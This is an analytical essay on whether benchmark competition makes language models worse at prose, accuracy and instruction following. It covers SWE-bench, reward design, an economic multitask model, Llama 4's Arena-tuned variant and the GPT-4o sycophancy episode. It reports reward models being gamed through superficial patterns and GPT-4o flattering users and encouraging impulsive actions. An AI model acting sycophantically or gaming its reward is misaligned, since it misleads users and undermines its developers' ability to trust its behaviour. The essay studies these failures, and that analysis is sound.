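# Does competition on agentic benchmarks make AI models worse at other things?

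## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

An agentic benchmark is a test in which an AI model must complete a multi-step task using tools, such as a shell, a browser or a desktop. A typical task is fixing a bug in a program. Companies that build large language models publish their scores on these benchmarks when they release a model, and compete for the highest score. Some users, investors and researchers believe that this competition has made models worse at other things, such as writing clear, interesting prose, getting facts right, finding details in long documents, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

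Jared Friedman made the strongest current version of the claim in Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* for winter 2027. Fogarty (2026) quoted it in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, a newsletter of November 16, 2026. Friedman wrote that language models have become worse at writing as they have become better at code and mathematics, and that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He argued that the cause is structural and the next release will not fix it, because the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style", and the major labs would always put coding and agentic work ahead of style if they had to choose.

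Y Combinator, an investor, publishes the list to find founders whose companies it might fund. In this entry, it asks for a model that people like talking to. That pitch makes sense only if the problem is real and the large labs aren't addressing it. The entry contains no measurements.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) proposed a more cautious version of the claim in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They suggest that training for code, mathematics and reasoning rewards right answers but not clarity, and that limits on how much text a model can handle at once then favor dense phrasing. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text hard to read. At least one lab has therefore partly reversed the decline, whatever its cause.

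### One task, from bug report to hidden test

SWE-bench, a widely used agentic benchmark for software, is built from bugs that users reported and programmers later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a user of SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). According to the error message, the function used a variable called kern before giving it a value.

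The model receives this bug report and a copy of SymPy from before the repair. It works through a scaffold, the software that lets it open files, run commands and make edits. In a typical run it would search for kernS, read the code, reproduce the crash, change the faulty lines and try the expression again. After it submits its edit, the grading program runs tests that were not given to the model. One comes from the SymPy programmers' own repair and checks that kernS now returns 2\*x/(x-1). It is called a "fail-to-pass" test because it failed on the old code and must pass on the new. Other tests, called "pass-to-pass", passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, a subset that OpenAI released after 93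 software developers helped screen out unfair ones.

Nothing else affects the score, so a model gets the same result whether it explains its repair clearly, in unreadable shorthand or not at all. The benchmark also covers only part of programming. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that most of the tasks are bug fixes, and that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour each.

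### How verifiable rewards work

A language model first learns to predict text. All later training is called post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward makes successful behavior more likely. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training with such rewards can very closely resemble an agentic benchmark. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the model read files, edited them and ran commands to resolve real GitHub issues, and unit tests determined the reward. Xiaomi built the system to handle more than 100,000 such tasks.

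*GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on their model of that name, gives the arithmetic of one common method. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt earns a reward, say 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

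Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so the algorithm reinforces the comments and closing message of a passing attempt as well as the lines that fixed the bug, even if the comments and message are poor.

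Open-ended writing has no such check, as *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out, because no program can test whether a short story works. Developers use other signals instead. The *GLM-5* team combined fixed rules, reward models that score answers, and language models that act as judges. It warned that a model can learn superficial patterns that raise its score from a reward model without getting any better. A lab thus has a more dependable training signal for code than for prose, which is a reason to favor code even if nobody publishes a leaderboard.

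### Four links that can each fail

The claim is true only if competition turns a benchmark score into a target, labs direct effort toward that target, the effort changes the model, and the change makes the model worse at something else.

Labs fairly clearly care about benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that scores on that benchmark became a standard part of leading model releases. But labs also build coding agents because customers pay for them. If demand alone explains this effort, labs would have made it without the benchmarks, and better benchmarks would change little.

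More effort on one thing doesn't always mean less effort on another, because a lab with a growing budget can spend more on code and just as much on prose. The developers of GLM-5 followed reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents with a general stage that covered writing, translation and role-playing.

A score can also rise with little change in what the model can do. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. This is evidence that those tasks were in the models' training data. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that surrounds the model. Brand and Denain cite a custom scaffold that raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2%. A gain from the scaffold gives no reason to expect the model to get worse at other things.

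Finally, the other quality may hold steady, or fall for an unrelated reason. Xiaomi's team reports in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that reinforcement learning on code tasks also improved results in mathematics, general reasoning and other agentic work. None of those is prose, so the results don't contradict Friedman's complaint, but agentic gains evidently do not always make a model worse at other things. A new version that scores lower than the old one on the same test has regressed, but this is a trade-off only if the choice that produced the agentic gain also produced the loss.

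### Neglect, interference and settings changes

Neglect is a trade-off in which a lab spends effort on one quality instead of another. *GLM-5* reports that training only on model-generated answers tends to produce verbose, formulaic text, and that the team added answers by human experts to counter this. If a lab skipped this step so that its staff could build more coding tasks, its model would write formulaic prose, even though the coding tasks themselves did not harm the prose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has explained GPT-5.2's writing in roughly this way.

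Interference occurs when training a model for one quality directly damages another. A model's skills share one set of numerical weights, so an update that improves one skill can disturb the rest. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), researchers trained a model on general chat and on mathematics, one after the other. The later training typically lowered performance on the earlier subject, and the loss was much greater when chat came first. In that case, the mathematics training undid part of the chat training, which had not been cut back.

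Friedman claims both that code rewards flatten style (interference) and that labs will always choose coding (neglect). Either claim could be true without the other. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also allows for both when it describes qualities that training with verifiable rewards "ignores or hurts".

A settings change lowers the quality of a model's answers through how the provider runs the model, without any further training. GLM-5's reasoning, for instance, can be switched off for a single turn, which saves time and money on easy requests. If a provider switched it off by default for short questions, some answers would immediately get worse even though the weights hadn't changed. Users would have trouble telling this from bad training, but the provider could undo it the same day.

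Neglect and interference need different remedies. Developers can repair neglect with more effort, such as more examples of good prose and more people to judge it. With interference, more of the same training may only move the damage around, since extra chat training after the mathematics can erode the mathematics. Developers then need a different training method. The *GLM-5* team used a form of distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another. The teachers were checkpoints, copies of the model saved at the end of earlier training stages. The current model writes an answer, and for each token the algorithm takes the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.3, the result is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is lower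 than the model's, the result is negative and the token becomes less likely.

Xiaomi's team tried a related remedy for what it calls the "see-saw" effect, using a separate teacher for each subject. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores from before and after that stage. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8 to 73.4, while a creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The best available teacher for writing was the model's own earlier version, so a perfect result would have left the writing score unchanged. The drop looks like interference that the remedy didn't prevent. But the stage mixed many subjects, and a single before-and-after comparison can't show which of them caused the drop or how much of it was chance.

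Other kinds of training can also make a model worse at some things. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its own model, says that some training with verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics, while training on human preferences partly worked against instruction following. To show that agentic training caused a loss of style, a lab would have to keep its training for writing fixed and add the agentic tasks. If the prose got worse, that would be interference; otherwise, neglect would be the better explanation for a decline in the released model.

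### What each kind of evidence can show

User complaints can reveal faults that no benchmark measures, but they are the weakest evidence about causes. The people who complain are self-selected, their expectations rise with each release, and they rarely know whether the provider changed the model or only its settings. Friedman relies on this kind of impression when assuring readers that they are "not just imagining it."

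Comparing the scores of successive releases can show that a model got worse and by how much, provided that testers hold everything else constant, including the scaffold and the reasoning effort (the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers). Published scores often don't meet this condition. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. The tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Paired testing, in which both versions answer the same items, removes some of the noise, but it doesn't identify the cause of a decline, because a new release usually differs from the old one in its data, design and post-training.

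A lab's own account can show that it allocated effort to meet a target, which no outside test can do, because only the lab knows how it divided its staff, data and computing power. Its admissions of failure deserve more trust than its boasts. An executive who says that the company put coding first is describing its priorities, but has not measured how well the model would have written prose under different ones. Technical reports are more specific and sometimes identify the training stage at which a skill got worse, but their writers have a product to present and choose which results to publish.

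Experiments give the best evidence about causes. Researchers train copies of one base model in two ways that differ in a single respect, then compare the results. A simpler version compares a model before and after one kind of training. In *HARPO* (2026), training on writing alone raised a creative-writing score from 16.95% to 43.35%, but it also raised the rate of hallucination (statements without support in the source text) from 7.34% to 24.31%. This is a trade-off by the strict definition because the same training produced both the gain and the loss. It is also the opposite of the usual complaint, because writing improved while accuracy fell.

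The models used in experiments differ from the ones people actually use. Clark and colleagues ran their training test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and they acknowledge that they could not follow leading models through post-training. A result like this shows that a mechanism exists. Showing that it affected a particular release would also require a regression of the predicted kind in that release and some record of what the lab did differently.

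## How competition makes agentic benchmarks a development target

### The race in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's reactions to its rivals since late 2025 show in unusual detail how a lab shifts its effort under competitive pressure. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On December 1, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, and on December 11 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro at launch, almost 5 points more than GPT-5.1 and over 12 more than Gemini 3 Pro. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work in 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

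OpenAI's best-known emergency, the "code red" of 2025, moved effort from agents to ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, for which staff were to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. The stated priorities were speed, reliability and personalization, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). The timing also doesn't support the idea that fear of Google led OpenAI to rush out a coding model, causing the weaker prose for which Altman later apologized. OpenAI's executives said that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so the model must have been complete before the memo.

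Three months later, OpenAI shifted effort the other way. On March 16, 2026, Arámburo of Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's leaders were about to refocus the company on coding and business users. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff that Altman and the chief research officer were deciding which areas to cut back. She warned against "side quests" and called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call" (Quartz, *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*). Soon afterwards, OpenAI wound down Sora, its video generator, to free resources for coding agents (Heath, 2026).

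Other labs were moving in the same direction. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, an April report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) counted at least one new checkpoint built for coding every week for three months. The headlines announcing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 and three other models emphasized agentic coding, long tasks or something similar.

### From a published score to a training decision

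A benchmark can influence a model at several points in its development. The most visible is the launch table, which compares a new model's scores with those of its rivals. Kan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's tables changed depending on how well its models compared. The GPT-5.4 announcement contained few benchmarks and no comparison with Anthropic's models, and they argue that this was probably because Claude Opus 4.6 would have won. The GPT-5.5 announcement included rivals again. But it listed SWE-bench Pro, on which GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7, at the very bottom, although OpenAI had recommended that benchmark to the whole industry two months earlier. A lab that hides a poor score evidently thinks the score matters to someone. OpenAI still released both models, so it did not require them to win the comparison first.

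Customers are one audience for these tables, and they switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic in data from the cloud company Vercel ran on models less than two months old. A business can't thoroughly test new models that often, so it may use published scores to decide which ones to try. After trying them, it can reach a different conclusion from the one the scores suggested. SemiAnalysis's own engineers tested GPT-5.5 for weeks, and some settled on a combination that no single ranking would have suggested, using Claude to plan and start a project and OpenAI's Codex to fix its bugs.

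Benchmarks also influence which training tasks a lab buys. Kan and colleagues say labs tune their models to public tests during reinforcement learning. They say Google had a budget of at least $100 million in 2025 for science and mathematics questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge. The sellers were Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which hire experts to write training data. Gemini 3 Pro then did far better on the exam. Kan and colleagues give no source for the budget, and the questions were not agentic tasks.

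Some of these sellers also write benchmarks. Mercor publishes Apex Agents, which tests banking, consulting and legal work in a simulated office, and Surge created GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents. A company that writes both training tasks and tests can use the same experts and formats for both, so its training tasks may closely resemble the test even if no test question leaks. For software, a lab can make such tasks itself, as Xiaomi did with its GitHub tasks.

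Finally, the lab must choose which checkpoint to release. Suppose checkpoint A scores 70% on a coding benchmark and 60 on a writing test, while B scores 71% and 52. A lab that ranks checkpoints by coding score will release B, giving up eight points in writing for one in coding. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so B's lead in coding could easily be due to chance. Choosing checkpoints this way can make the released model worse at writing even if the budget and training method stay the same.

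### What one widely used index rewards

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into one number called the Intelligence Index. Version 4.3, from September 2026, had ten evaluations:

| Evaluation | What the model does | Weight | Agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Completes office projects from thousands of files | 15% | Yes |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produces professional documents and spreadsheets | 10% | Yes |
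| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business applications | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes technical work through a terminal | 10% | Yes |
| SciCode | Writes code for scientific problems | 10% | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts (10%) without making up answers (5%) | 15% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 10% | No |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasons over long texts | 5% | No |
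| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-level academic questions | 10% | No |
| CritPt | Solves research problems in physics | 10% | No |

Four of the ten evaluations are agentic, and they carry 40% of the weight. That share has risen unevenly. It was 50% in version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June as "a shift toward agentic workloads", fell to 40% in September, and rose to 60% in October with version 5, in which five of nine evaluations are agentic.

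The index's weights determine how much a lab can gain from each skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the index, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, was 19.2 points higher than Sol's, and this added 1.9 points to its index score. That is about the same as the two-point gap between the joint leaders, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 in third place.

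The index also takes points off a model that makes up more answers, and AA-Briefcase includes comparisons of how professionally the work is presented. But no part of version 4.3 tests fiction, conversational style or refusal of harmful requests, so a model could get much worse at all three and keep its rank. (Artificial Analysis launched a separate safety index on December 1, 2026.) In June, the company removed IFBench, a test of instruction following, because it no longer distinguished the leading models, so a lab's next model could do worse on IFBench without losing any index points.

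Artificial Analysis evidently expects labs to target its index. In September 2026 it doubled the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers to 40% to make the index harder to game, and version 4.3 raised the weight to 45%. Secrecy prevents a lab from training on the exact questions, but the lab can still concentrate on the kind of work that the index rewards.

### Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model

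The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this situation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could pay for measured results. In one of their examples, a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

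In a simple version of the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The employer pays α for each unit of the measured task. Effort has a cost, C(t₁, t₂), and the agent adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of each effort. The agent still does some of the unmeasured task, because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people find a certain amount of work worthwhile without extra pay. Differentiating the two conditions gives the effect of a stronger reward:

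dt₁/dα = C₂₂ ÷ (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ ÷ (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the marginal cost of effort on each task rises as the agent does more of it, and the denominator is positive under the model's standard assumptions. The effect on the unmeasured task therefore depends on the sign of C₁₂, the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, and a stronger reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If it is zero, effort on the unmeasured task doesn't change, and if it is negative, that effort increases.

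Now let the agent be a lab, with t₁ its effort on coding and t₂ its effort on prose. The numbers are invented:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₂

The third term means that the tasks compete (C₁₂ = ½), because they need the same researchers and chips. The last term is a benefit of 6 per unit of prose effort that the lab gets regardless of benchmarks, from satisfied subscribers or pride in its work. The lab's two conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ = α and t₂ + ½t₁ = 6. If the reward for coding is also 6, the solution is 4 units of each. If the reward for coding rises to 9, coding effort doubles to 8 and prose effort falls to 2. The lab values prose as much as before, but working on prose now means giving up work on code that has become more valuable.

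Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

| Situation | Reward for coding | Benefit from prose | Coding effort | Prose effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Stronger reward for coding | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| The same, but subscribers leave over bad prose | 9 | 7.5 | 7 | 4 |
| The same, but the lab's costs of effort halve | 9 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| The same, but the tasks do not compete | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

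The last three rows start from the stronger coding reward. Prose returns to its old level if subscribers punish the decline or if the lab's capacity grows enough, and it never declines if the two kinds of work draw on separate resources. The example covers only neglect; with interference, prose could get worse even if the effort spent on it stayed at 4.

Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best reward from the employer's point of view when only one task can be measured:

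α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement. Suppose that a unit of coding is worth 10 to users and a unit of prose 8. Without noise, the best reward for coding is 10 − 8 × ½ = 6. This is well below what coding is worth because a stronger reward would reduce the prose too much. Noise lowers the best reward further. If rσ² is 4/3, the denominator is 2 and the best reward falls to 3.

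In the AI industry, however, no single party sets this reward. Customers, investors and journalists respond to scores for their own reasons, and an investor impressed by a coding score loses nothing when a chatbot writes badly for someone else. The combined reward for high scores could easily be stronger than users as a whole would choose, though this doesn't follow from the model.

### How well the model fits AI labs

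Good evidence from OpenAI supports the model's central assumption that tasks compete for the same resources. Simo told reporters in December 2025 that the code red was a way to "define things that can be deprioritized". Three months later she told staff that leaders were again choosing what to cut. Neither step would have been necessary if OpenAI could put more effort into one project without taking resources from others.

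But the 2026 reports name Sora, not writing, as what lost resources. A lab can free up resources for coding agents by closing a video product and leave its writing team alone, so competition for resources doesn't prove that coding and prose compete closely with each other. Altman's explanation of GPT-5.2 is better evidence of that because it concerns coding and writing in one model. Other pairs of skills may help each other. Xiaomi found that training on code improved mathematics, which suggests that C₁₂ can be negative.

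The assumption that the second task earns no measured reward fits less well. Prose affects subscriptions, and a company with a chat product as large as ChatGPT has a strong reason to protect it. The code red was a response to a threat to that product. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described it as an effort to speed up improvement "in focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025). In terms of the example, Gemini 3 raised OpenAI's benefit from a better chat product, so OpenAI put more effort into improving it.

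This correction probably works more slowly for prose than for code. A coding score is available on the day of release, whereas subscribers leave over months and for many reasons, including price and better rival products. A lab may therefore see its coding gains well before it can tell whether worse writing has lost it subscribers. Labs can measure conversational quality more quickly by asking people to choose between two answers, but they can also over-optimize for those choices, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4.

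### Benchmark pressure and customer demand

Everything so far could also have happened without leaderboards, since businesses pay a great deal for coding agents. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), published in August by the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about $2.5 billion in February and over $14 billion in June. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was about $65 billion by the end of July, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Claude Code was thus bringing in more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, before counting what other companies paid to use Anthropic's models in their own coding tools. Simo's "wake-up call" was about this kind of success.

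Labs also compete for these customers in ways that benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and within days Codex and a related product had 8 million weekly users. When OpenAI announced that it had passed 7 million, Anthropic responded within hours by extending a promotional price and raising Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. On the day of the release, OpenAI also merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop application and introduced a new mode for office work. Both changes made its agents easier to find, so the surge in users doesn't show that customers were responding to GPT-5.6's benchmark scores.

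Anthropic has a further motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market prospectus as saying that its core plan is to use AI to speed up its AI research, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A lab with that plan would train models to write and run code even if no customer wanted them to.

The models with the top scores are not always the most in demand. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use models from many companies, the ten top-performing models handled 55% of use in early 2025 but only 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from The Information cited in 李's *AI模型遭遇消费降级*. Selland's *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026) found that about 80% of the volume went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to those priced at $5 or more. Yet labs kept releasing expensive models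 and advertising them as the best in the world.

That is weak evidence that labs compete for scores beyond what customers want. OpenRouter measures volume in tokens, which understates the share of spending on models that charge five times as much per token. Large companies often buy directly from a lab and so don't appear in the data. A top model can also be worth building if customers use it only for their hardest tasks, or if the lab uses it to train cheaper ones.

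Customer demand seems to influence OpenAI and Anthropic more than benchmark competition does. It explains when OpenAI refocused, and it brings in more money than any leaderboard position could. Benchmark pressure is easiest to see in what labs publish and, if Kan and colleagues are right, in the training data they buy. It may matter more to a lab with few paying customers, which needs a high score to get noticed.

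Changes to an index could show more clearly whether labs follow the index or their customers, because they alter the reward for a skill without altering what customers need. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 to version 5 of its index, it removed AA-LCR and halved the weight of GDP.pdf, so tests of answering questions about long documents fell from 15% of the index to 5%. Models trained after October 2026 should improve more slowly on such tests than earlier models did if labs follow the index, but at about the same rate if they follow customers. To check this, testers would need to keep running AA-LCR for several generations of models and choose tests that still leave room for improvement. IFBench would be of little use because the leading models' scores were already close together near the top.

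Private tests can also help separate the effect of leaderboards from that of customer demand. If a lab tunes its models to public benchmarks, they should improve more on those benchmarks than on new, unpublished tasks of the same type and difficulty. Customer demand would not explain such a gap. The difficulty has to match because a model may score lower on a private test only because the test is harder. Even without a gap, leaderboards could be having an effect, since a lab might respond to them by improving agentic skills in general.

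Researchers could also look at qualities that customers want but benchmarks don't measure. SemiAnalysis's engineers reported in April 2026 that coding models now completed most everyday tasks, and that their complaints were mostly about style, design decisions and speed. If labs respond mainly to customers, those qualities should improve even where no benchmark measures them. This comparison is getting harder as benchmarks begin to measure these qualities. FrontierCode 2.0, which joined the Artificial Analysis index in October, grades software changes using both tests and a list of review criteria.

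The most direct evidence would be a lab's own release records. They would show which scores a checkpoint had to reach, and what the lab did when customers in a trial preferred one checkpoint but another scored higher on the benchmarks.

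## Llama 4 and GPT-4o, tuned to chat ratings

In spring 2025, two labs trained models to please people in conversation. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to win votes on a chat leaderboard, and OpenAI added users' ratings to the rewards for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. If only agentic training made models worse at other things, these two models should have shown no such losses.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

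Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena and now just Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site doesn't automatically check whether an answer is right, so a vote records only the visitor's preference.

The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

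P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 2 in 60% of their contests. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. Only the gap between two ratings has meaning on this scale. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, and one rated 10 points above it about 51%. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a plain average of win rates would mislead because some models face weaker opponents than others.

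They also say that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, so being able to find details in a long report doesn't help a model win votes. The site's visitors are disproportionately software developers, who may ask more puzzles and mathematics problems than other people do.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Elo score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which placed it second on Chatbot Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version for download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's documentation described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

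The site's operators then published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often included emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the operators added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

Many models on the list had nearly equal scores, so the fall of 30 places was less severe than it sounds. Length and formatting don't seem to fully explain the experimental version's high rating. With the site's optional style control setting, which adjusts ratings for both, that version fell only from second place to fifth. Visitors must have liked something else about it too, perhaps its tone or the content of its answers.

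Meta told The Verge that it experiments with "all types of custom variants". It had not explicitly broken the site's rules, but in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model for human preference. Arena's rules are now stricter, and a policy updated in April 2026 requires a lab to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release.

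It is hard to tell whether the chat tuning made Maverick worse at anything else, because outsiders couldn't run the experimental version on other tests. The released version scored only 28.1% on a test of understanding long stories at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the customization for Arena can't explain that low score, because the released version wasn't the customized one.

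Two indirect signs suggest a trade-off. First, Meta wrote that the hardest part of Maverick's post-training was balancing image and text input, reasoning and conversational ability. Second, fine-tuning on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers could leave the model too little room to explore during reinforcement learning, lowering its accuracy, particularly in reasoning, code and mathematics. Meta therefore discarded more than half of its example answers, the ones it judged easy, and kept both kinds of fine-tuning light.

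The other sign comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta would have had no reason to do this if one version had been the best at everything. However, LeCun has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

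### Picking one winner from 27 variants

Meta tested many variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Singh and colleagues collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. A lab could test as many variants as the site had room for and publish only the score of the one it released.

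This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good, because each measured score is partly luck and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points more than a single variant would on average. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions that did differ scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

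Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It calculated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any lab could test several variants. Since January, Arena had helped Cohere test nine models before release. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

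Arena is right that new votes reduce the effect of luck on a variant's rating, but they don't remove real differences between variants. Arena welcomes helping labs find their best model, though "best" here means the one that visitors prefer. Singh and colleagues write that a lab usually ends up with several candidates that excel at different tasks, and that a clear lead on a chat leaderboard can decide which one it releases. A chat rating can therefore lead a lab to release a less accurate candidate, just as a coding score can lead it to release a checkpoint that writes worse. Willison complained that Arena's first reply did not address this kind of cherry-picking.

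Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters for the same number of steps, varying only how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to see whether the gains carried over.

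| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge differs from its live site, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. It does show that training on this data can greatly improve chat results without improving knowledge. The evidence that it harms knowledge is weak. If it did, more Arena data should have done more damage, but the copy trained with 70% Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, which could be chance. The Arena data also replaced other training data, including mathematics and code, so even a real loss might come from removing that data.

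### How user ratings changed GPT-4o

OpenAI's case is clearer because the company released the model and then explained what went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

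That was OpenAI's second account, published on May 2. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

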